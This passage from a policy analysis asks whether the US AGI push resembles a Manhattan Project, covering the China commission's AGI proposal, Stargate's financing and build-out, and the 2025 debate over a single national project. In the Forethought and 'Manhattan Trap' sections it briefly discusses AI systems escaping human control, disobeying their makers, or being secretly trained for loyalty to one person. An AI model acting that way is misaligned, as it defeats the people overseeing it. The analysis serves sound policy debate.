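Kuiken's answer is right about who did the work, but it leaves out Groves's command over the contractors and the government's ownership of the plants. Under that answer, a contract with an AI company might include similar terms, or it might only buy access to a model the company was going to build anyway.

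Axios also asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese government. Schriver thought the administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation, and said complacency would worry him more. Neither described any safety work the program would do. One critic who read the full list of recommendations found a request to investigate the safety testing of consumer products and medical devices from China, but nothing about AI safety.

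### The recommendation against the six tests

The table scores only what the commissioners wrote, since a president could have used the same authority in several ways.

| Test | What the recommendation provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI is the stated aim, though the definition sets two standards | Pass |
| Money | Federal funding for companies, with no amount and no share of the total | Unclear |
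| Command | Authority to sign contracts, with no official in charge of the research | Fail |
| Consolidation | Contracts with a number of companies, with no merger | Fail |
| Secrecy | No mention of security clearances or secure sites | Fail |
| Ownership of results | The program would "acquire" AGI, but on unstated terms | Unclear |

Under the recommendation, the government would be a very large customer with the right to be served first. This fails the command test, so the recommendation does not describe a government-led project, let alone a Manhattan Project.

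The money test would also have been hard to pass. In *Two Loops*, commission analyst Luong (2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone invested at least $350 billion of capital in AI in 2025. To pay for most frontier AI work, Congress would have had to appropriate hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Some of Donald Trump's allies had used the phrase even more loosely. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a draft executive order they had prepared in case he returned to office. The order would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, begun an immediate review of burdensome regulations, and created industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Post linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank staffed by former Trump officials, which said the draft was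 not its official position.

The draft fails the goal test because several military AI projects do not amount to an attempt to build AGI. Its plan to put industry in charge of evaluation is also evidence against federal command. Trump signed the first AI order of his second term in January 2025, and it included no Manhattan Projects.

### Was China racing?

The commission's case depended on the United States having a rival in the pursuit of AGI. The Washington Times reported that Kuiken told a hearing on the report that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. That describes the consequences of China winning, but it isn't evidence that China was trying.

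On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for that reason in it and did not find it. The 793-page report had only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely compared Helberg's remark to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

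Lovely also looked at China's public 2017 national plan, which aimed for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set targets for industry size, laws and ethical norms, and Lovely saw nothing in them about building AI smarter than any human. He also found basic errors by the commission, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model.

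One reader replied that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, after ChatGPT had changed almost everyone's expectations. The reader also thought the technical slips were irrelevant, because people who garble a product's name can still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely accepted that public statements prove little, but answered that the failure of a commission devoted to China to produce evidence of a race is itself some evidence that there isn't one.

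Lovely's answer is weaker than it looks, because the commissioners also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, which might have contained the best evidence. But Kuiken's explanation to Axios makes this less likely. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them if it was further ahead than anyone thought. This is an argument for acting without evidence, and it would justify a crash program in almost any technology. Someone with solid intelligence of a Chinese AGI program would hardly argue this way.

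DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave Kuiken's argument some support in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter limits on chip exports. But R1 did not show whether the Chinese government had decided to race for AGI.

By March 2026 the commission's own research was much closer to Lovely's view. Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasted it with "general AI", the usual Chinese term, which refers to broadly capable systems, not specifically ones that rival the human mind. As Luong describes it, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and expect leadership to come more from wide use than from a single breakthrough. She leaves open whether the government prefers this approach or adopted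 it because advanced chips are in short supply.

The figures in her paper fit either explanation. xAI's Grok 4, the largest American language model of 2025 by training compute, used roughly 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese one. One estimate put capital spending by China's main cloud providers that year at less than $40 billion, against the $350 billion for the four American companies, though another put the Chinese total at $98 billion.

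Even people who favored a hard line on China had moved away from describing a close race. In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions were greater than its abilities. Fast copying is a real problem for American companies, but better security or stricter chip controls would address it more directly than a Manhattan Project.

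### What Congress did with the idea

By December 2026 Congress had not established or funded the program, and no bill to create it appears to have reached a vote. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, lawmakers were busy with reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The nearest thing to a response was a provision in the annual defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including systems that might approach AGI, and to plan how the military should adopt and control them. The committee's job is to make policy for such systems, and it has no mandate to build one.

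Congress sometimes takes up the commission's ideas, usually after a delay. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commission came up with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The bill had not passed when he spoke, but a version of it became law in the same December 2025 defense act. Congress could therefore still act on the AGI program after two years without doing so. But an AGI program would need enormous sums, while forbidding agencies to buy from a few foreign companies costs the Treasury little.

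By autumn 2026 Congress was also arguing over whether to slow frontier AI down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a month dominated by this debate, in which Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), the lawyer Zoë Baird called on Congress to create a new commission to work out the government's role, on which she described Congress and the president as far from consensus.

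House Republicans focused on a narrower race for market share, which had little to do with who reaches AGI first. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses were already widely using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee said no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Its first group of recommendations came under the heading "Build the American Alternative".

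### The commission's later reports

The commission dropped the idea from its public recommendations a year after proposing it. None of the 27 recommendations printed in full in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for an AGI program. The remaining one, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and may include some version of the proposal.

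Quantum computing took the place that AGI had held in the commission's recommendations. The commissioners asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with "significant funding", new laboratories and an institute for quantum software. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) presented this as the main news of the report. The reasoning was similar to the earlier case for AGI. The commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break codes and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This time the commissioners acknowledged that they were presuming this. They were also more specific about where they wanted results, naming cryptography, drug discovery and materials science.

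The AI recommendations on the 2025 list were mostly controls. The commission wanted American firms to stop selling the most powerful exportable chips to China and instead rent access to them through the cloud, where the provider can monitor for military use and cut off a customer.

Of the commission's 2025 proposals, the one for a drone factory most resembles the Manhattan Project's organization. The factory would be government-owned and contractor-operated, and could switch quickly between different kinds of unmanned aircraft and boats. The commission also specified which official would set it up. Its AGI recommendation had not specified an owner, an operator or an official to set up the project.

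The commission published its next report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia described do not include an AGI program. The commission wanted independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before anyone used them in critical infrastructure or for other sensitive purposes. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers needed. This certification would serve part of the DX rating's purpose by keeping scarce chips for American use, but it would not require a federal program to receive them.

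USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, as the commission's chair and vice chair. In August 2026, Kuiken told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was for a national data strategy, according to an account of the interview by the Chinese news site Guancha.

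## Stargate: a private venture announced at the White House

On January 21, 2025, the day after he returned to office, Donald Trump announced a $500 billion program to build AI data centers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood beside him at the White House. The program, called Stargate, was a private venture, and builders had been clearing land for its first site, in Abilene, Texas, since mid-2024. The setting made it easy to mistake Stargate for the government's answer to the China commission, which had asked Congress for a Manhattan Project two months before the announcement.

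OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centers for OpenAI and would start spending $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, which Verdict identified as Abu Dhabi's AI investment vehicle. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son became chairman. OpenAI called the venture a critical step on the path to AGI. At the event, according to Just Security, Son predicted that AGI would come "very, very soon", followed by artificial superintelligence.

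Within hours Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump and ran a rival AI company, wrote on X that "they don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the Texas site. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, one of Stargate's technology partners, told CNBC only that he was good for his $80 billion, the amount Microsoft planned to spend on data centers that year. Trump said the companies were putting up the money, with nothing from the government.

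Musk seems to have been roughly right about the shortage of cash but wrong about what it implied. Introl's *What $500 billion in AI infrastructure actually looks like*, a contractor's blog post and so not the best authority, puts the contributions of SoftBank and OpenAI at $19 billion each, for 40% stakes. The total of $38 billion is well short of the first $100 billion. But developers of large buildings usually borrow most of the money against rent that a tenant has promised to pay, so it mattered more whether lenders believed OpenAI would pay.

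### How the companies pay for it

The joint company announced at the White House seems to have done very little. According to Particle.news' *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, a summary of investigative reports, the company still had no staff or dedicated leader after months of argument over who would own and control the data centers. The technology writer M. G. Siegler thought Stargate existed only in name. By April 2026, Stargate was mostly a label for a series of separate deals, and OpenAI no longer described it as a new company. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published that month, OpenAI called it "OpenAI's long-term effort" to obtain compute and warned that the financing and partnership structures "may evolve".

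In each deal, a developer such as Crusoe at Abilene arranges the land, buildings and power. Investors put in some equity, and lenders supply most of the rest because a tenant has signed a long lease whose rent will repay the loan.

Oracle is the tenant at most of the sites, and it also buys the chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. Lenders are more comfortable with Oracle's promise than with OpenAI's because OpenAI is a young company that loses a great deal of money. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, in a deal that Converge Digest valued at more than $300 billion over five years.

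Oracle has had to borrow heavily to meet its part of the deal. w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* put Oracle's net debt, including lease obligations, at $105 billion in November 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected it to reach as much as $290 billion by 2028. Oracle's lease commitments had risen from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter.

Chip suppliers also help to finance their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. In October its competitor AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares very cheaply as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. Critics call these deals circular because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Such deals can make sense when a growing customer is short of cash, but they also make demand look stronger than it would if every buyer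 had to raise the money elsewhere.

OpenAI's role is mainly to commit to future purchases. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), drawing on a review of the company's accounts by the technology news outlet The Information, reports that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and had spent just $46 million on capital equipment that quarter. It also had about $665 billion in off-balance-sheet purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips.

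In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July the plan had grown to about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to a presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over those years. The plan depends on revenue growing almost tenfold in four years, or on investors covering the gap if it doesn't.

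### Who bears the loss if demand falls short

The contracts for OpenAI's largest site, in Pike County, Ohio, show most clearly who bears the financial risk. OpenAI (2026) announced the project in August. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI pays only for completed capacity, so SB Energy, its investors and its lenders bear the risk until the capacity is built.

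After that, much of the risk passes to Nvidia. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site. If SB Energy then has to sell, Nvidia pays the difference between the agreed value and the sale price, up to $105 billion. As a hypothetical example, if the agreed value were $200 billion and the best offer were $120 billion, Nvidia would owe $80 billion. If the best offer were $50 billion, Nvidia would pay $105 billion, and the owners and lenders would lose the remaining $45 billion.

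Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* calls this a contingent residual-value guarantee, which is different from spending $105 billion on the campus or guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reports that the first phase covers about 4.25 GW, with an option for Nvidia to support 3.8 GW more. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reported that Nvidia cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion after considering as much as $250 billion.

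The guarantee has an obvious weakness. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing has collapsed, and Nvidia would then be in trouble too because its own sales would be falling.

Oracle's shareholders and lenders would be the first to bear the loss at the Oracle sites. Oracle disclosed in late 2025 that most of its new data center leases run for 15 to 19 years, far longer than its big five-year contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would still owe the rent and would own chips that had lost most of their value. OpenAI's investors would also lose money, but no more than they had put in.

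None of these contracts makes federal taxpayers liable, but a collapse on this scale could still put pressure on Washington to step in. People were already arguing about that before Nvidia offered its guarantee.

### The argument over federal loan guarantees

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. Under such a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender charges less interest and is willing to lend more. The government might never pay anything, but it takes on a risk that private lenders would otherwise charge for.

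Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annual revenue was roughly $20 billion.

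The denial was narrower than it sounded. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In a letter on October 27, the company had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit to AI data centers and to provide grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. Aid to a factory that makes grid transformers is ordinary industrial policy and would benefit many companies besides OpenAI. But the tax credit would have lowered the cost of OpenAI's own buildings, so the company arguably wanted public money for Stargate in some form, even if it did not want a guarantee.

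If any one frontier company is replaceable, as Sacks argued, the government has no reason to rescue it, and even less reason to merge the companies or run them. Aschenbrenner had expected officials to see AGI as a matter of national survival, but ten months after the Stargate announcement the White House was treating AI companies as competitors in an ordinary market. Altman also suggested that the government could build and own data centers and keep the gains, a precursor to proposals for public shares in AI companies.

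OpenAI got its guarantee nine months later, from Nvidia.

### From Abilene to Ohio

Abilene is the only Stargate site in the United States known to be running. The research group Epoch AI tracks it with satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first of eight buildings was fully operational by late September 2025 and the second in December. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW) of power for computing. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around the beginning of November, which would bring the site to 824 MW. That is enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

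OpenAI has already used the site to train GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in record time but fell behind on the next two.

Some gigawatt figures for these projects count only the power that reaches the computers, while others include cooling and everything else on the site. Abilene is 0.8 GW by the first measure and 1.2 GW by the second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) initially reported 0.6 GW running at Abilene in April, but a corrected version cut this to 0.3 GW a few days later.

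The table gives total site power unless otherwise noted. The first seven sites come from the April report, and OpenAI added the last two over the summer.

| Site | Planned power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, probably all eight by November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction; state permit for its gas plant in November 2026 |
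| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction; gas supply delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction; nothing running in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Mainly a factory for servers; no large data center visible in early 2026 |
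| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Power contract in July 2026; first power due in 2028 |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for computing alone | Lease in August 2026; first 0.8 GW due in 2028, the rest by 2032 |

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of securing (putting under contract) 10 GW in the United States, about three years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that 2 GW of the total came from Amazon, which was not among the partners at the White House. The target had also changed, since the January 2025 announcement gave it in dollars and did not mention gigawatts. Even on the larger measure, Abilene is about an eighth of 10 GW, and the two newest sites would roughly double what OpenAI has under contract.

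The partners' total spending is hard to determine. The $31.2 billion at Abilene is an estimate for finished buildings and their chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects $53 billion for the Shackelford site, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects $32.5 billion for the Milam site. The builders have already spent some of that. Still, after almost two years, the equipment known to be working had cost less than a third of the $100 billion the partners said they would start spending immediately.

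OpenAI has also scaled back its plans. In March 2026 it dropped an expansion that would have taken Abilene to about 2.1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, citing Bloomberg, attributed this to a failure to agree on financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Microsoft took the extra capacity. OpenAI also paused a project in Britain and abandoned one in Norway.

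That summer OpenAI took on the much larger sites in Georgia and Ohio. The Georgia campus would cost more than $30 billion, according to 李 in the Chinese news report *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*. The report also describes OpenAI taking over more of the design work from its partners. OpenAI was giving up capacity it could have had fairly soon for a larger amount later, most of it after 2028, so the cuts are poor evidence that the program is shrinking.

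The delays are a bigger problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of labor and material shortages. New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused the route of a gas pipeline for the $165 billion Doña Ana site, and the pipeline company moved its date to February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). In September Oracle invoked force majeure there, a contract clause that excuses a company for events beyond its control. It asked to postpone lease and loan payments, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026), though Oracle maintains that the site will open on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects that the site will be finished in late 2028.

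By October, at least 47 large data center projects in the United States had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year, according to a Financial Times count relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. SB Energy, which has to build the Ohio campus, was among the companies that put off or shelved plans to go public. After the November elections, in which candidates who favored limits on data centers did well, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

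### What the government contributed

The federal government's contribution to Stargate in January 2025 was the White House announcement and Trump's promise there to use emergency powers to help the companies build their own power plants. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. The AI Action Plan that July included faster federal permits for data centers.

The Energy Department later listed 16 federal sites where technology companies might build, including the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. In March 2026, the department announced a partnership there, which CBS News covered in *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. OpenAI's campus will stand partly on private land and partly on land the department controls. The plant once enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, so the location gives some basis for the comparison with the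 Manhattan Project, though little else supports it.

Tariffs both hurt and helped Stargate. Duties on steel, aluminum and copper raised building costs, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that worries about tariffs had slowed SoftBank's efforts to finance the venture. But the administration exempted servers and many chips from the broad tariffs it had announced that April. Japan also promised $550 billion for projects in the United States as part of a deal for lower tariffs, and the Ohio campus's gas plant was one of the first projects Trump approved. Baxtel, a data center directory, puts the Japanese funding at $33.3 billion and lists the US government as the plant's owner. If the listing is correct, the government will own a power plant that serves OpenAI, but other accounts do not confirm it.

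Congress has not appropriated money for Stargate. No government stake in the venture or guarantee on OpenAI's data centers has been announced, and no government official is in charge of the work.

White House support also did not remove the obstacles that slowed construction, because states made many of the decisions. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in autumn 2026. It then allowed 620 gas engines, with a combined capacity of about 2.6 GW, at the Shackelford site (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). The governor-elect had campaigned on pausing such permits again. Wartime officials had ordered people off the land at Hanford, but in 2026 one state official in New Mexico could hold up the pipeline for a $165 billion project by refusing a route.

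### Public and private spending compared

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated what the peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo would cost today. For Apollo they used 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), or $244 billion, twice the Congressional Research Service's share because it counts all of NASA, not just the Moon program. The table gives every figure per year and uses the same economy of about $30.5 trillion.

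| Spending | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo program alone, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, peak of the Apollo years | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Stargate's pledge, averaged over four years | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's July 2026 compute plan, averaged over 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, 2025 | At least $350 billion | 1.1% |
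| Amazon, Meta and Google, plans for 2026 as of early that year | About $500 billion | 1.6% |

Stargate's pledge, spread over four years, almost exactly matches the Manhattan Project's peak annual share of GDP in each year. OpenAI's program is only part of the private total. Four companies together spent nearly three times that share in 2025, and three of them planned to spend a combined total of about four times that share in 2026. Some of their money goes abroad or to ordinary cloud computing, so the figures overstate spending on American AI, though probably not by enough to change the comparison.

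Berg and Ho then asked how large a training run a national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed the government started the project, the project pooled the private sector's AI chips, spending reached the levels of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and political support was ample. They said they were not predicting that any of this would happen.

They made the estimate in two ways. First, they assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. At mid-2025 prices a dollar bought about 22 billion arithmetic operations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, and doubling the result to account for less precise arithmetic, gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and pooled the results, which gives about 27 million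 H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two and is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Such a cluster would need 7.4 GW of power. Berg and Ho thought this was achievable because the industry already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas power in 2027, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They listed several things that could make the estimate wrong, including a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the chips, and the time researchers need for smaller trial runs before they risk a very large one.

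The government's money matters less in this estimate than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. Berg and Ho noticed that $244 billion a year was roughly what private buyers would spend if the existing trend continued, and the companies' spending has since gone well past that figure. The government would contribute by pooling everyone's chips, which would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and, they thought, bring progress forward by about a year. The government could also override local objections to pipelines and power plants, and in 2026 that might have helped OpenAI more than federal funding.

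If OpenAI finishes the first seven Stargate sites by 2029, they will hold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is three-quarters of the total in Berg and Ho's national project, and OpenAI would reach it two years later and without the government. However, the chips would be spread across seven sites, and OpenAI would need many of them to serve customers, so it could not easily use them all for one training run.

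Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast has held up well so far. In Situational Awareness, he expected the largest cluster of about 2026 to have the equivalent of a million H100s, use about 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars, and Abilene matches all three. For about 2028, he expected a cluster with ten times as many chips, using 10 GW and costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The Ohio campus will be about that size when it is complete in 2032, but it will have only 0.8 GW in 2028. For about 2030, he expected a trillion-dollar cluster using 100 GW, and no Stargate plan comes close to that.

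He was less accurate about who would pay, at least up to the end of 2026. Private money has taken the industry further than his forecast of trillions from Congress implied. But the slow pipelines and postponed share sales of 2026 are the kind of delay he thought would require the government to step in. They could still give a later government a reason to intervene before his 2028 deadline.

### Stargate on the six tests

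| Test | Stargate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Data centers for OpenAI, which presents them as a step toward AGI | Pass |
| Money | Private equity, loans and supplier guarantees, with some federal land | Fail |
| Command | OpenAI decides what its researchers pursue | Fail |
| Consolidation | One company's compute, while its rivals build their own | Fail |
| Secrecy | No move of the research under security clearance | Fail |
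| Ownership of results | OpenAI owns the models, and mostly Oracle and SoftBank own the chips | Fail |

The goal test is the hardest to judge, because a data center can be used to train an AGI or to run an ordinary chatbot. Stargate meets the test because its sponsors say they are building it for AGI, just as the Oak Ridge plants counted as part of the bomb project because of their stated purpose.

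Stargate may have moved the industry further from the merger that Aschenbrenner expected. When OpenAI gave up the extra capacity at Abilene, Microsoft took it, and Meta had reportedly also been interested.

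## The 2025 debate over a national project and the AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, two days after the Stargate announcement, Donald Trump signed an order directing his advisers to write a national plan for AI, which took them six months. Around that time, researchers outside government were arguing over a merger of the leading American AI efforts into one federally controlled project, which Aschenbrenner had forecast. Most of the detailed papers came from skeptics, who had to set out the case for a project before arguing against it.

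### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) is the most even-handed comparison. Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, called it a rough research note and hedged nearly every conclusion.

The security argument for a single project is that it would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them with, and access to the government's best defenses. Forethought accepted this, all else being equal, but doubted that all else would be equal. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would attack it earlier and harder. It would also be large, with more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter. And the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging anything. Forethought concluded that stealing a model from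 one project would probably be harder, but that China, which had great resources and the strongest motive, might still succeed. On this view, centralization would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, the main concern.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raised a supply chain problem that no merger would solve. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, and other data center components come through supply chains that China could use for surveillance or sabotage. A national project built from existing parts might therefore contain Chinese back doors from the start, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

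Supporters also argue that one project would be safer because companies racing each other are tempted to skimp on testing. Forethought judged this benefit real but probably modest, since teams inside a single project can race too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes encourages safety, such as when companies look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible.

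The effect on the race with China is harder to work out, and Forethought could not say which of the opposing effects would be larger. Pooling American chips would speed up the project and lengthen the American lead. That could reduce the pressure to race, because a country with a long lead has more room to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Berg and Ho later estimated that pooling would bring progress forward by about a year. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing ones. And a president who had created it to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause it, however long the lead.

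The third argument, which Aschenbrenner had also made, is that a federal project would be under democratic control. Forethought replies that a single project would face less outside scrutiny. For example, someone could secretly train an AI system to be loyal to one person, and the people best able to detect this work at rival AI companies. With no rivals, few outsiders would have the skill to find it or a reason to expose it. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And a president can pay close attention to one project much more easily than to five, so a single project would be more closely tied to the White House.

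The best answer to this is to design the project carefully. Congress could limit its legal powers, and the project could share its models with private companies that would adapt them and sell access. Forethought suggested a version that would do only the initial training and the safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) went further, assuming a single project under direct government control and discussing which safety features it should have. Forethought worried that such rules are policy, and that a project with enormous power could persuade or pressure the government to drop them, whereas competitors would still exist after a rule change. This seems right, although a government strong enough to rewrite its own rules could probably also pressure several private companies.

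Forethought's best guess was that centralization would be bad on balance, mainly because it concentrates power. That guess depends partly on the risk from AI systems escaping human control, which Forethought put below 10%. It said it might judge a single project differently if the risk were greater. Someone who expects AI to escape control by default, and who thinks competition between companies makes this more likely, could accept every step of the analysis and still want a single project.

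The note also disputes the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law works against monopoly, and the government can get deeply involved through contracts without merging the companies.

### Whether rivals would allow it

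Forethought asked whether a national project would be a good idea, assuming the United States could simply build one. Two other papers questioned that assumption, arguing that other nuclear powers might attack the project.

Corin Katzke, who had co-written *Soft Nationalization*, and Gideon Futerman, who had written *Against Aschenbrenner*, returned to the subject in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). This time they accepted their opponents' premises. They argued that people who want to race to superintelligence must believe it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Such people must also believe that governments understand this and act to ensure their own survival. Without defending either premise, Katzke and Futerman tried to show that anyone who holds both should be afraid to race.

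If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or even by a limited military strike. Good security increases this danger, because if China can't keep pace by stealing the project's results, it has to choose between attacking and losing.

The premises also increase the danger of losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. To gain a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve very quickly, before other countries could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the project avoided war and kept control, a few officials or executives would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the United States as the country had over China, and Katzke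 and Futerman thought American democracy would probably not survive that.

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still reply that China will race anyway. That would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman thought it was a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the one that races gets 2 and the other gets 0.

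Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one-ninth, or about 11%, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

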